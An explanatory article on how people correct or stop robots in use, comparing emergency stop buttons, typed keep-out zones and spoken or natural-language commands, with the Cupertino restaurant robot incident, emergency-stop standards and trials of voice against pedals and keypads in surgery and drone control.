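# Correcting unsafe robot behaviour with natural language, buttons and typed commands

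## How people correct a robot that is already in use

Correcting a robot in use means changing what it does after its makers have delivered it. A person may stop it, steer it away from something, or give it a rule to follow from then on. They can do this with a button or other physical control, a command from a fixed list, or an ordinary sentence. These ways of giving a correction are called correction channels. Stop buttons are much older than robots, while corrections in everyday language have become practical more recently, largely through AI models that handle text and images together. The channels differ in how fast they work, how often they fail and how much a person can express through them. These differences matter most when the robot is about to do damage or hurt someone.

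### Why designers cannot write every rule beforehand

Engineers can identify some safety constraints before a robot is deployed. For example, they can read the position of the walls off a floor plan and program the robot to keep clear of them. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, point out that many other constraints appear only once the robot is working in a particular place with a particular person. A floor plan won't show a coffee spill. An expensive rug may be off limits because its owner cares about it, while a neighbour with the same rug may let the robot drive over it. The robot can also drive over an exercise mat until somebody lies down on it.

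Better sensors solve only part of this problem. Home robots commonly build a map as they drive, using software that works from shape. A rug or mat is nearly flat, so it looks like free floor on the map. It is forbidden because someone values it, and the robot cannot measure that value.

Whoever is in the room does know, but that person is seldom an engineer. A non-expert operator is someone who uses or supervises a robot without training in robotics, such as a tenant, a waiter or a patient. They cannot edit the robot's software, and often have no clear idea what the robot can see or which words it responds to.

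### Three channels and two distinctions

The first channel is physical input, such as pressing a stop button or pedal, moving a joystick, or pushing against the robot's arm. The second is a set list of commands that people type, say or choose from a menu. The designers defined the effect of each command in advance. The third is natural-language feedback, in which people give a correction or constraint in their own words and the robot must interpret it.

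People often confuse "voice", which refers to the medium, with "natural language", which refers to how freely the user can word a command.

| | From a set list | In the person's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | "Stop", one of ten words the robot listens for | "Careful, there's coffee on the floor by the fridge" |
| Typed | The corner coordinates of a keep-out rectangle | The same sentence about the coffee, typed into an app |

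Speech can go wrong because of noise, accents or a bad microphone, whether the speaker chooses from a list of commands or talks freely. Free wording, spoken or typed, can also go wrong because the robot has to link the words to objects, places and motions in its surroundings, which roboticists call grounding. A robot that receives a typed "keep out of the wet bit" can't mishear it, but still has to find the wet bit. A spoken "stop" from a list of ten commands needs no grounding. So when an experiment finds that buttons work better than speech, it matters a good deal whether the speakers were choosing from a list or talking freely.

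The distinction between the first two channels is slightly less clear on a screen. Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean maker of legged robots, includes an emergency button in its control software that has the same effect as the red one on the robot's back. It makes sense to treat the software version as a button too, though it helps only a person who has the screen at hand.

### One coffee spill, three corrections

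Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing a kitchen towards the table, and there is a puddle of coffee in the way. The robot's policy is the program or trained model that chooses its next action from what it senses. In the experiments by Santos and colleagues, the policy was a planner that searched for the motion with the lowest score on a cost function, a formula that defines good behaviour. Their cost function added the distance to the goal and a heavy penalty for entering an obstacle. The coffee is not on the map, so it carries no penalty, and the planner, working as designed, picks a path straight through it.

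An emergency stop is a dedicated control that overrides all other functions and halts the robot until someone resets it. When a person notices a hazard, such as a puddle, and presses the button, the robot's electronics override its motion commands and the robot brakes. On Rainbow Robotics' machine, the joints then resist movement and accept no further commands, and the robot may sink to the ground. The robot does not have to interpret an instruction, so errors arise either when the person tries to press the button or while the robot brakes. The person may be too far away or may press the wrong control. SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* describes a cleaning robot with separate buttons for emergency stop and pause. The robot also needs room to stop, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and more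 on slopes.

The emergency stop also leaves the robot's goal unchanged. *Releasing the emergency stop*, from the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, warns that the old navigation goal may still be set, in which case the robot heads for it as soon as the user releases the stop. In the kitchen, the robot may drive into the coffee if the person releases the stop before wiping the floor.

**Entering a keep-out rectangle.** The person finds the puddle on a phone map and types two opposite corners of a rectangle around it, say (2.0, 1.0) and (2.6, 1.5) in metres. The software adds the rectangle to the failure set, which holds all the robot states that must never occur. A safety filter, a controller that overrides the policy when the robot gets close to a forbidden state, then steers the robot away. The most likely errors are that the person misreads the map or mistypes a digit. The software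 will keep the robot out of whatever rectangle was entered, even if it is in the wrong corner of the kitchen. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position also shifts the zone, so if the estimate is off by 30 centimetres, the robot will avoid a patch 30 centimetres from the puddle.

Typing is also slow. The small wheeled robot that Santos and colleagues used had a top speed of half a metre per second. If the person needs twenty seconds to read the map and type the numbers, the robot can travel ten metres in that time, which is longer than most kitchens. The rectangle is therefore suited to a spill that the robot will meet later.

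**Saying "avoid the spill".** This chain is the longest. In a system like that of Santos and colleagues, with a microphone in front, it runs as follows:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. Noise can corrupt the one word that matters. (A typed sentence skips this step.)
2. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together, draws a box in the camera picture around whatever best fits the phrase. It may pick the wrong thing, or find nothing because the puddle is out of view.
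3. The software uses the camera's depth readings to project the box onto the floor plan. A box is a crude outline for a puddle, and a bad depth reading moves it.
4. The projected area joins the failure set.
5. The software recomputes the safety filter for the enlarged set, while the robot keeps moving.
6. When the robot comes close to the new zone, the filter replaces the policy's velocity command with its own.

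The typed rectangle and the spoken sentence go through the same steps from step 4 onwards. Before that, a person typing a rectangle has to locate the coffee on the map, which is slow and carries some risk of error. If they speak a sentence instead, a model locates the coffee, and they may have no way to see the location it produced.

Santos and colleagues measured how much the wording affects the size of the zone. In a simulated home, the phrase "floormat and weights" gave a zone 0.83 times the true size of the exercise area, while "exercise station" gave one about four times too large, covering most of the room. These results come from one detector in one simulated scene, so the exact ratios mean little elsewhere. But a person under pressure is probably more likely to use the vague phrase. In their timing test, step 5 took three seconds, and the simulated robot could travel at up to a metre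 per second. When the command came late, the robot entered part of the zone before the filter steered it out.

### What a correction can change

A correction can act at several levels inside the robot, which differ mainly in how long the effect lasts. The choice of channel does not determine which level the correction acts on.

| Level | What changes | In the coffee example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
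| Halting | The robot stops moving | It stands short of the puddle | Until someone resets it |
| Current motion | Speed or direction right now | A nudge of the joystick to the left | Seconds, then the policy resumes |
| Plan | The route or the order of steps | "Go round by the window" | Until the robot replans or finishes |
| Cost function | The price of some behaviour | Wet floor becomes expensive to cross | As long as the new price stands |
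| Standing constraint | The failure set | No route may cross the puddle | Until someone deletes it, even if the floor has dried |
| Trained policy | The model's learned parameters | Retraining teaches it to go round spills in general | Until further training |

A robot can behave differently depending on whether its planner treats a correction as a cost or as a constraint. Suppose a simplified planner picks the route with the lowest total of metres travelled plus a penalty *w* for crossing a puddle of coffee. The straight route through the puddle is 5 metres and the detour is 8. With *w* = 2, the straight route totals 7, so the robot drives through the puddle even though somebody has told it that coffee is bad. With *w* = 10, the straight route totals 15, so the robot takes the detour. A constraint rules out the straight route whatever the numbers, but if the puddle fills the only doorway,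 no route remains and the robot is stuck.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe two dangers in translating rules from language. Rigid translations of several rules can contradict one another and leave the planner with no solution. A translation that misses what the speaker took for granted lets the planner follow the rule as written and still do something unsafe. They recommend turning a worded restriction into an explicit representation that engineers can inspect and the planner can use, because later modules cannot reason reliably about a loosely worded sentence. The opposite approach is to give the sentence straight to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Nothing then forces the model to comply, and some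 VLAs disregard prohibitions.

In their survey, Kim and colleagues sort safety methods by whether they act at planning time, when the policy generates actions, or during execution. Halts and live corrections act during execution, while language feedback that reshapes the robot's objective acts when the policy generates actions. They class the evidence for both live correction and objective shaping as empirical, which means researchers have seen these methods work in tests but have neither proofs nor bounds on the probability of failure.

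### What to measure

Latency is the time from the start of a person's input to the change in the robot's motion. It includes the time it takes to say the sentence, so a person in the kitchen would wait longer than the three seconds in the timing test above, which cover only the recomputation of the filter. Misreading a correction can be worse than missing it, because the robot may do something new and more harmful than continuing into the coffee.

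Range of expression means how many different corrections a channel can carry. A stop button carries only one. A rectangle can cover any patch of floor but can't express "until it's dry". A sentence can express nearly anything, but the robot can act only on what its software can represent. The system of Santos and colleagues turns every phrase into a zone on the floor, so it couldn't represent "go slowly near the coffee". Persistence is how long the correction holds, which can be too short or too long. The same system adds each new zone to the earlier ones and has no step for removing any, so the area of yesterday's spill stays off limits. Workload is the effort and attention the correction requires, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Typing on a map takes both hands and draws the person's eyes away from the robot when they most need to watch it.

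### How 1X sells these channels to buyers of NEO

NEO is a 66-pound, 5-foot-6-inch humanoid home robot from the company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that it would start chores at "the click of a button or a simple verbal command". The order page, 1X's *NEO*, emphasises voice control, saying that owners can "speak naturally" to the robot and use every feature without a device. Owners can also use a phone app for scheduling chores and monitoring, and can pilot the robot remotely with the app and a virtual-reality headset. A January 2026 press release made a broader claim, describing a robot that can turn "any request" into an action (1X, 2026).

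Almost all of this is about getting the robot to start something. The closest equivalent to the keep-out rectangle is the "no go" zones in the home, which Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports as a privacy feature. Under safety, 1X lists physical features such as a soft covering, no pinch points and low-inertia drives. The order page lists no stop control. NEO may well have one, since a sales page is not a manual, but 1X evidently did not think mentioning it would help sell the robot. At its stated walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO would travel just over four metres during a three-second delay.

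For difficult chores, a 1X employee may correct the NEO robot instead of its owner, guiding it remotely at scheduled times. In a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026), an article that first appeared in October 2025. 1X has updated the software since then, so the test is a poor guide to the robot's current abilities.

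As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of 1X's humanoid robot NEO in a paying customer's home, and so no record of how untrained owners correct one. In *NEO Factory* (2026), dated 30 April, 1X reported 10,000 first-year orders and promised that the first robots would ship that year, though some customers would wait longer. The robots it was then producing went mainly to its own staff for testing at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and noted the chief executive's promise of deliveries within the year.

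## The Cupertino restaurant robot and the emergency stop button

A two-minute video shows staff at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggling to stop a humanoid robot. The restaurant belongs to Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain. The robot entertained guests by dancing, greeting them and giving high-fives, but did not serve food. The video went viral in mid-March 2026, but the incident may have happened earlier. Ngo (2026) wrote in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* on 18 March that it had happened "a few weeks ago".

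### What happened beside the table

The robot waved its arms and kicked its legs while customers laughed and filmed. Then it got too close to a table and its hands began hitting the tabletop, sending chopsticks and sauce flying, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. One employee tried to pull it away and couldn't. Two more came to help, but the robot kept marching in place while they held it. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze mid-dance.

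An employee said the only damage was a few spilled sauces. TechCrunch's *Employees had to restrain a dancing humanoid robot after it went wild* (2026) points out that it could have been much worse, because hot pot restaurants serve very hot soup at the table.

During the struggle, one employee was looking at her phone. Ngo writes that she was trying to open the robot's control app, while TechCrunch says only that "perhaps" she was. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* instead describes the staff fumbling with a remote control. None of the three reports quotes her. The app is the most likely explanation, but this is a guess from the video.

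Accounts of the cause also differ. Employees told the Mercury News, a local newspaper, that it was human error and that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", as quoted by The Daily Beast. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was part of a pilot and had come closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, so that "the limited space affected its movement". The company's statement, which SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reproduces, doesn't mention a wrong button. Haidilao denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control, and said its movements were preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026).

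Both accounts can be true. A guest may have asked for the robot to come closer, and an employee may then have started the wrong routine. The employee's phrase covers both the dance and the tight space. None of the coverage cites the robot's logs, so a software fault remains possible, but both accounts explain the incident without one. In both, the robot performed a dance that would have been harmless on an open floor, and the people beside it had to stop it.

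### Whether the robot had a stop button

Many viewers assumed the robot had no emergency stop button, while others assumed it did. TechSpot quotes one viewer who asked why there wasn't a big red power button on its back. eWeek reports that Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC, "confirmed" that the robot had to have a kill switch, but she appears to have been talking about robots in general rather than to have inspected this one. Boran, in *The robot didn’t go rogue*, leaves open whether it had one and argues that this matters less than whether staff can switch the machine off at once and have practised doing so.

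TechCrunch thought the robot looked like an X2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, which did not immediately reply to its questions. Nobody seems to have confirmed the model. If it was an X2, the manual from AgiBot answers much of the question. The robot stands 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. It comes with a PlayStation 5 controller and a phone app, and its emergency instructions refer to these two devices. Several of the controller's button combinations interrupt what the robot is doing, with quite different results:

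| Mode | Buttons pressed together | What the joints do | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | L1, R1 and Create | Go slack | Collapses |
| Damping | L2, R2 and Create | Resist movement but can't hold a position | Sinks slowly and may fall |
| Standing preparation | L2 and X | Lock in position | Stands, but doesn't balance itself |
| Stable standing | R2 and X | Push back towards a standing posture | Stands and keeps its balance |

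L1 and R1 are on opposite shoulders of the controller, so the emergency stop more or less takes two hands, which a person holding the robot back doesn't have free. On the phone, the user taps a button in the upper left corner of the app and then has to confirm. Confirming makes sense for a command that drops the robot on the floor, but it slows the person down in an emergency.

KTVU described the robot freezing mid-move, but the emergency stop in the manual would have left it limp in the employees' arms. A switch to one of the standing modes fits KTVU's description better, or perhaps the dance ended. So even if the robot was an X2, there is no good evidence that anyone used its emergency stop.

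The manual also tells owners to train every operator in emergency response and to keep people and objects a metre away from the robot while it performs. It forbids anyone to intervene physically until the robot has stopped and is switched off. The Cupertino staff intervened before then, though they probably had little choice while they looked for the right control.

### How an emergency stop works

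On an industrial machine the emergency stop is a piece of electrical hardware, and usually works like this:

1. Somebody hits a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The button latches in the pressed position.
2. The push forces a pair of electrical contacts apart. A rigid part does the pushing, because a spring might not be strong enough to separate contacts that have welded together.
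3. Current stops flowing through the safety circuit. Many machines run two such circuits through the button, so that one stuck contact can't defeat the stop.
4. A safety relay detects the loss of current and cuts the power to the motors. Brakes close on the joints that have them.
5. The button stays in until someone twists or pulls it out. The machine remains still until somebody gives a separate command to start.

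The emergency stop circuit carries current during normal operation, and the machine stops when that current is lost. A cut cable or loose plug therefore stops it too. The stop does not depend on the main computer, which may be the part that has gone wrong.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling other protections such as the release of a trapped person. The stop command must hold until someone resets it by hand at the device used to trigger it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Under the standard, an emergency stop is a backup, so a manufacturer can't fit one in place of guards or other protective measures.

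The stop button on Rainbow Robotics' legged robot follows this pattern. The user turns the button clockwise to release it, then presses "Stance" in the control software to make the robot ready again. On the X2, a single command (L2 and X) cancels the stop and puts the robot into a new posture, which the manual describes as sitting in one passage and standing in another. The second confirmation in the X2's app is also hard to reconcile with a single human action. AgiBot calls the function an emergency stop, but it falls short of what a factory engineer would mean by the term.

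### Why the circuit has a failure rate and a speech recogniser doesn't

ISO 13850 requires the stop function to reach at least "performance level c", a grade defined in ISO 13849-1. At that level, the average probability of a failure that leaves the stop unable to work is between one and three in a million per hour. A machine running day and night would have one such failure about every 38 to 114 years on average.

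Engineers can work out such a number because switches and relays wear out in ways that manufacturers can measure. A manufacturer presses many buttons over and over and records the number of presses by which a tenth of them have failed dangerously. Engineers call this number B10d, and they use it to estimate the mean time to a dangerous failure:

mean time in years = B10d ÷ (0.1 × presses per year)

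Suppose B10d is 100,000 and staff press the button once a week. The estimate is then 100,000 ÷ 5.2, or roughly 19,000 years. The figure for the whole circuit is much lower because the relays and motor drives further along it are used more heavily. Engineers then adjust for whether there are one or two circuits, how many faults the system can detect itself, and whether one event, such as a flood, could disable both at once.

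A speech recogniser has no comparable figure. Its microphone and chip wear out, but most of its errors occur when the hardware is working properly. It can miss a word because the speaker has a cold, a tray has just hit the floor, or its training data included nobody with the speaker's accent. Developers can measure an error rate on a set of recordings, but the rate holds only for similar speech and noise.

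Testing in the actual room helps, but it takes many trials. If a recogniser catches every one of *n* shouted stops, the tester can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than one shout in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 shouts without a miss. The result applies only to those voices in that room, and a software update may mean repeating the test. A recogniser that listens for a single word may be very good, but its maker can't say how good it will be in a restaurant where it hasn't been tested.

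### How fast people reach the button

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) measured how long people take to reach a stop button on a teach pendant, the hand-held panel that technicians use to program an industrial robot. At the time, each manufacturer decided where to put the button. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a Japanese survey which found that a third of robot injuries involved programming, and that erroneous robot movements caused half of those.

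Collins built a dummy pendant that could take a button in any of ten positions: two on each side, three on top and three on the front. The button was either half an inch or one inch across. Twelve men aged 21 to 30, none of whom had worked in robot programming or maintenance, stood behind a plywood barrier and watched an industrial arm repeat a task. Each held the pendant in his left hand and kept three fingers of his right hand on a touch pad. At random moments the arm made an erratic movement, and the man had to lift his fingers off the pad and hit the button. After 20 practice runs, each man did this 60 times, three for each combination of button size and position.

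| Where the button was | Half-inch button, average seconds | One-inch button, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0.164 to 0.169 | 0.147 to 0.158 |
| Top | 0.163 to 0.167 | 0.156 to 0.163 |
| Right side | 0.144 to 0.147 | 0.138 to 0.142 |
| Front | 0.120 to 0.138 | 0.110 to 0.121 |

Participants pressed the larger button faster in all ten positions, by about 7% overall. They were fastest when the button was on the front of the panel, probably because the hand could move there in one direction but had to change direction to reach the sides or the top. Both effects were statistically significant, but the differences among positions on the same surface were not. Collins recommended putting the stop button on the same surface as the other keys and making it more than half an inch wide.

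Unlike usual reaction times, these exclude the time the men took to notice the erratic movement and decide to act, because the clock started when their fingers left the pad. The conditions were also about as good as they could be, since the men expected a malfunction, had practised, were watching the robot and had the panel in their hands.

The best and worst averages differ by only 0.059 seconds. An X2 walking at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second would cover about nine centimetres in that time. A difference that small can matter to a technician whose head is next to an industrial arm. In a restaurant, the controller's location matters far more than this difference. If a waiter needs ten seconds to fetch it from the counter, the robot dances for ten more seconds.

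### What the button can't do

The button's main weakness is that someone has to get close to the robot to press it. If the button is on the robot's back, that means stepping up to a machine that is swinging its arms. A wireless controller solves that problem for the person holding it, if it is charged. The X2's controller runs for about five hours, and according to the manual, low power may prevent the robot from changing modes.

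Pressing the button also gives the robot no information about what was wrong. If the Cupertino staff had restarted the same routine in the same place, the robot would have hit the table again.

The third limit applies to machines that need power to stay upright. A factory arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes can hold it when the power goes, but a two-legged robot falls over. AgiBot warns repeatedly that the X2 will collapse, advises using a protective frame, and tells users to avoid the emergency stop unless they really need it. A 35-kilogram robot falling beside a table with a pot of boiling broth could do more harm than the dance.

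ISO 13850 offers a partial solution by permitting two kinds of stop. A machine can cut motor power immediately, or it can use the motors to come to a controlled halt and then cut the power. A humanoid could use the second kind to crouch or sit before going limp, but this takes time and the robot has to keep its balance throughout. If the balance software has failed, the controlled stop may fail too, so the designer probably still needs an immediate cut as a backup.

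### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive whose clause on emergency stops is much the same. Machinery must have at least one emergency stop device, unless the device would not reduce the risk or the machine is portable and held or guided by hand. The controls must be easy to identify, clearly visible and quick to reach. The rules on availability, holding and resetting resemble those in ISO 13850, but the regulation is binding law.

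The regulation also requires the device to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These requirements can conflict for a humanoid, because the quickest stop makes the robot fall. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to resolve this conflict in its risk assessment.

A newer requirement in the regulation goes beyond stopping. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with some autonomy, people must be able to correct it at all times so that it stays safe. The regulation doesn't specify a channel for these corrections. It is also unclear how far the phrase covers a robot whose model stopped learning before it went on sale. The requirement would hardly cover a preprogrammed dancer like the one in Cupertino, and EU law doesn't apply in California.

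Standards for humanoids are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that stay upright only through active control. The drafters have to decide what counts as a safe stop for a machine that falls without power. The draft covers industrial use, so it wouldn't apply to a restaurant entertainer, and an ISO standard isn't binding until a law or contract refers to it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the main safety standards were lagging behind the technology. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reported on 5 December that a Chinese draft ethics standard calls for a one-click switch to turn off a humanoid's emotions rather than its movement.

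### The case for a spoken stop

In Cupertino, three people had their hands on the robot while one of them apparently also tried to work a phone. If the robot had responded to a spoken "stop", any of them could have halted it without letting go. A spoken command would also work for someone carrying a tray or standing across the room, and for a guest who has never seen the controller. Because "stop" is a fixed command, it avoids the seconds of delay that interpreting a whole sentence can add. Saying it takes perhaps a third of a second, which is longer than the reach times in the NIOSH experiment but much shorter than a search for the controller.

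The X2 could not have offered this, at least with the software its manual describes. Its voice commands cover waving, hugging, walking, singing and scratching its head, but not stopping. The robot picks up speech only through a separate wireless microphone and needs a network connection. Voice commands also have lower priority than the controller and the app, the other two control sources. AgiBot planned to add a built-in microphone in an update, which would let bystanders speak to the robot but would not by itself give them a stop command.

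A robot may miss a spoken stop command in a noisy room, and a dancing robot may add to the noise by playing music through its own speaker. If a cable in a stop circuit breaks, the current stops and so does the machine. A dead microphone produces the same silence as a room where nobody is asking the robot to stop, so the failure can go unnoticed. Engineers can have the microphone send a regular signal to prove that it is working, but this doesn't prove that the recogniser will understand the next person who shouts.

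Frightened people may also shout words that aren't on the robot's list of stop commands, such as "no" or "whoa", or shout in a language it can't recognise. The designers can add more words, but then the robot will stop more often by mistake, for instance when a delighted guest calls out "don't stop". If the spoken command triggered the same collapse as the X2's emergency stop, the robot would fall each time it stopped by mistake.

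A spoken stop should therefore do something milder than the button. It could end the dance and return the robot to a balanced stand, so that a false alarm would only pause the show. The button would still cut the power. The spoken stop then seems worth having, since it gives people one more way to halt the robot. The remaining worry is that staff who are used to shouting will shout two or three times before they reach for the button, but this is a guess that a restaurant could test in an afternoon.

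## Voice against pedals, buttons, mouse and keyboard in surgery and drone control

Surgeons have steered robots with spoken commands since the 1990s, and drone operators have tried the same in simulators. Several research teams have compared voice directly with hand or foot control by having people do the same task both ways. These trials show how well a machine recognises a word from a list, how soon it responds and how precisely a person can steer by speaking. Because they all used fixed commands, they don't show whether a robot can interpret free language. None tested how quickly people can stop a robot that is about to do harm, so they give only indirect evidence about the spoken "stop".

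### The AESOP camera robot

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts and watches a screen showing the view from a laparoscope, a thin tube with a lens and a light. An assistant normally holds the laparoscope because the surgeon's hands are busy with the instruments. AESOP, a robot arm from the Californian company Computer Motion, took over this job. The surgeon could steer it with a hand control, a foot pedal or spoken commands.

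In *Laparoscopic visual field*, Allaf, Jackman and colleagues (1998) compared pedal and voice control of a laparoscope, expecting voice to do better. They built a course like a baseball diamond inside a surgical training box, with four bases at different heights. Five surgeons had to steer the laparoscope round the course and stop with a crosshair entirely on each base. Each surgeon did five runs with the pedal and then five by voice, and repeated both sets two weeks later. Before using voice control, each surgeon recorded 23 words six times so the system could learn their pronunciation.

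| Average per run | Foot pedal | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first day | 43 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Times the surgeon overshot a base | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Interface failures | 1.4 | 4.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. An interface failure was anything that drew the surgeon's attention away from the operation and towards the controls. This meant looking down to find the pedal or, with voice, a command that the system missed or misheard. Counting these together slightly favours voice, because a glance at the floor takes a moment, while a misheard command can send the camera the wrong way. Allaf and colleagues warn that this could be a hazard during an operation.

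The voice control had two modes. In one, the camera kept moving until the surgeon told it to stop. In the other, each command moved the camera by a small fixed step, and the surgeon repeated the command until it reached the right position. This stepping mode probably explains why voice was slower but more accurate than the pedal, as Allaf and colleagues suggest. If so, a pedal that moved the camera in the same small steps might have been just as accurate.

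The comparison had biases in both directions. Three of the surgeons had used the pedal in operations about twice a week for the previous six months, and the other two had used it occasionally. But everyone had already steered round the course five times by pedal before starting with voice, so voice benefited from that practice. The task also favoured the pedal because it had no pauses. In a real operation the surgeon moves the camera, works for a while and then has to find the pedal again, whereas a microphone is always in place. The pedal would therefore cause more failures than it did in the laboratory.

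With practice over the first day's five runs, average times fell from 59 to 36 seconds with the pedal and from 114 to 81 seconds by voice. Voice times were still improving when the runs ended, but the best voice average was slower than the worst pedal average. Two authors were unpaid consultants to Computer Motion, though the results were unfavourable to its new product.

### A newer recogniser and the same gap

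Speech recognition improved greatly over the next 27 years, yet voice still did poorly against hand controls. For *Evaluating Human-Robot Interfaces for Maneuvering Surgical Laparoscopes using Robotic Scope Assistant Systems*, Basha, Anbatawi and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 researchers from a hospital surgery department in Qatar. The participants used a head tracker, an eye tracker, a small keypad, a 3D joystick and a microphone. All had experience developing surgical technology, but none had steered a laparoscope with these devices before.

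In one task, participants followed a curved track about 8.5 centimetres long in a simulation. In the other, a real robot arm held the laparoscope, and participants had to centre its view on five circles, each a centimetre wide, on a model of tissue.

| Device | Track, seconds | Track, seconds spent off the path | Circles, seconds | Circles, overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | 109 | 2 | 163 | 1.3 |
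| Joystick, one direction at a time | 120 | 2 | 157 | 1.2 |
| Eye tracker, camera follows the gaze | 120 | 1 | 180 | 2.8 |
| Head tracker, camera follows the head | 176 | 9 | 183 | 3.4 |
| Voice | 203 | 30 | 237 | 4.8 |

Voice wasn't always last. In the modes where a movement only selected a direction, the head and eye trackers averaged more overshoots on the circles than voice did.

Keypad and voice are the most useful pair to compare here because both moved the camera along one axis at a time at a constant speed. Participants could therefore make the same movements with either, but they took 94 seconds longer on the track by voice. They were also slower by voice on the circles, but that difference was not statistically significant. Basha and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to delay. The recogniser took time to detect and interpret each command, and people often repeated themselves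 while it was still processing the first attempt. Unclear speech, accents and background noise also caused problems.

In this experiment, participants set the direction with a spoken command such as "Move-Left", then started and stopped the movement with a foot switch. They never had to say "stop", so a late spoken stop can't explain the overshoots. The foot switch may account for some of the lost time, since the keypad and joystick didn't need one.

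The hand controls had an advantage because the participants had nothing else to do with their hands, whereas a surgeon would have to stop operating to press a key. Basha and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not measure workload. Of the six earlier comparisons they list, including the AESOP trial, two favoured foot control over voice, three had no clear winner, and one, in gynaecological operations, favoured voice over a hand control.

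### Why steering favours the hand

If a camera keeps moving until someone stops it, the overshoot depends on its speed and on the latency of the stop command:

overshoot = speed × latency

In an invented but plausible example, a surgical camera has to travel 80 millimetres and may overshoot by at most 5. If a pedal stops it after 0.2 seconds, it can move at 25 millimetres a second and arrive in 3.2 seconds. If a spoken "stop" takes 0.8 seconds to work, the camera can move at only about 6 millimetres a second and needs nearly 13 seconds. For the same precision, quadrupling the delay quadruples the travel time. A practised speaker can compensate by saying "stop" early, but only if the delay is about the same every time.

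Moving in steps avoids the overshoot but also adds time, because each step needs its own command. With 5-millimetre steps, the same journey takes 16 commands, or 16 seconds at one command a second. The AESOP trial showed a similar pattern.

Hands and feet can also express an amount, such as when someone pushes a joystick further to mean "faster", while "left" from a list of spoken commands means the same thing however the person says it. *Performance evaluation of a foot interface to operate a robot arm* describes a test in which ten novices guided a robot arm along complicated paths, using either a pedal that allowed continuous control or buttons that moved the arm along one axis at a constant speed. With the pedal, they worked about 30% faster and moved about 60% more smoothly, at a similar error rate of around 2.6%.

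That experiment did not test speech, but a list of spoken direction words controls a robot in much the same way as those buttons, and would probably have the same disadvantage even with perfect speech recognition. Designers can add commands such as "slower" or "a bit left", but each takes time to say, and someone has to decide how far "a bit" is.

### Drone control stations

An autopilot often flies the drone, and much of the operator's work is entering data, choosing options and looking at pictures. *Multi-Sensory Interfaces for Remotely Operated Vehicles* (Calhoun and Draper, 2006) describes a simulated control station with a map at the top, the camera picture at head height and the command menus on displays lower down. To use a menu, the operator has to look away from the camera picture and may have to go through several pages and key presses to reach the right item. With voice control,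 the operator can name the item directly without looking away or moving their hands.

In 2003, Draper and colleagues compared speech with manual data entry while participants controlled a simulated drone by hand. Speech interfered less with the control task than manual entry did, according to Baber, Morin and colleagues (2011) in *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*. Williamson, Draper and Calhoun (2005) also compared speech with manual input in a drone control station simulator, and concluded in *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain* that speech had a clear military benefit.

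The advantage of speech in the 2003 experiment makes sense because the participants' hands were already busy. Baber and colleagues instead tested vehicles that followed their routes by themselves. Students watched the camera pictures from one simulated aircraft and one ground vehicle, turned the cameras to look for numbered cubes, classified each number as odd or even, and responded to warnings about the vehicles. They used an Xbox gamepad, speech, or whichever they preferred at the time. Each button press or spoken command moved the camera by the same amount.

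The students responded to warnings most slowly when they had only speech and fastest when they could use both channels. They also gave far fewer commands with speech alone, which Baber and colleagues take as a sign that speaking was more demanding, but the students reported no difference in workload. They always used both channels together last, after practising with each one, so practice may explain part of the advantage, although performance did not change significantly from run to run.

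When the students could use both speech and a gamepad, 13 turned the camera with the gamepad and classified the cubes aloud, three used the gamepad for everything, and one used only speech. These choices add up to 17 students, although Baber and colleagues give the number as 16 elsewhere in the paper. The students seem to have worked out for themselves that speech suits a choice between named categories and that the hand is better for aiming. A week later, the same students supervised up to five vehicles, and their responses to warnings slowed more when they used speech than when they used the gamepad.

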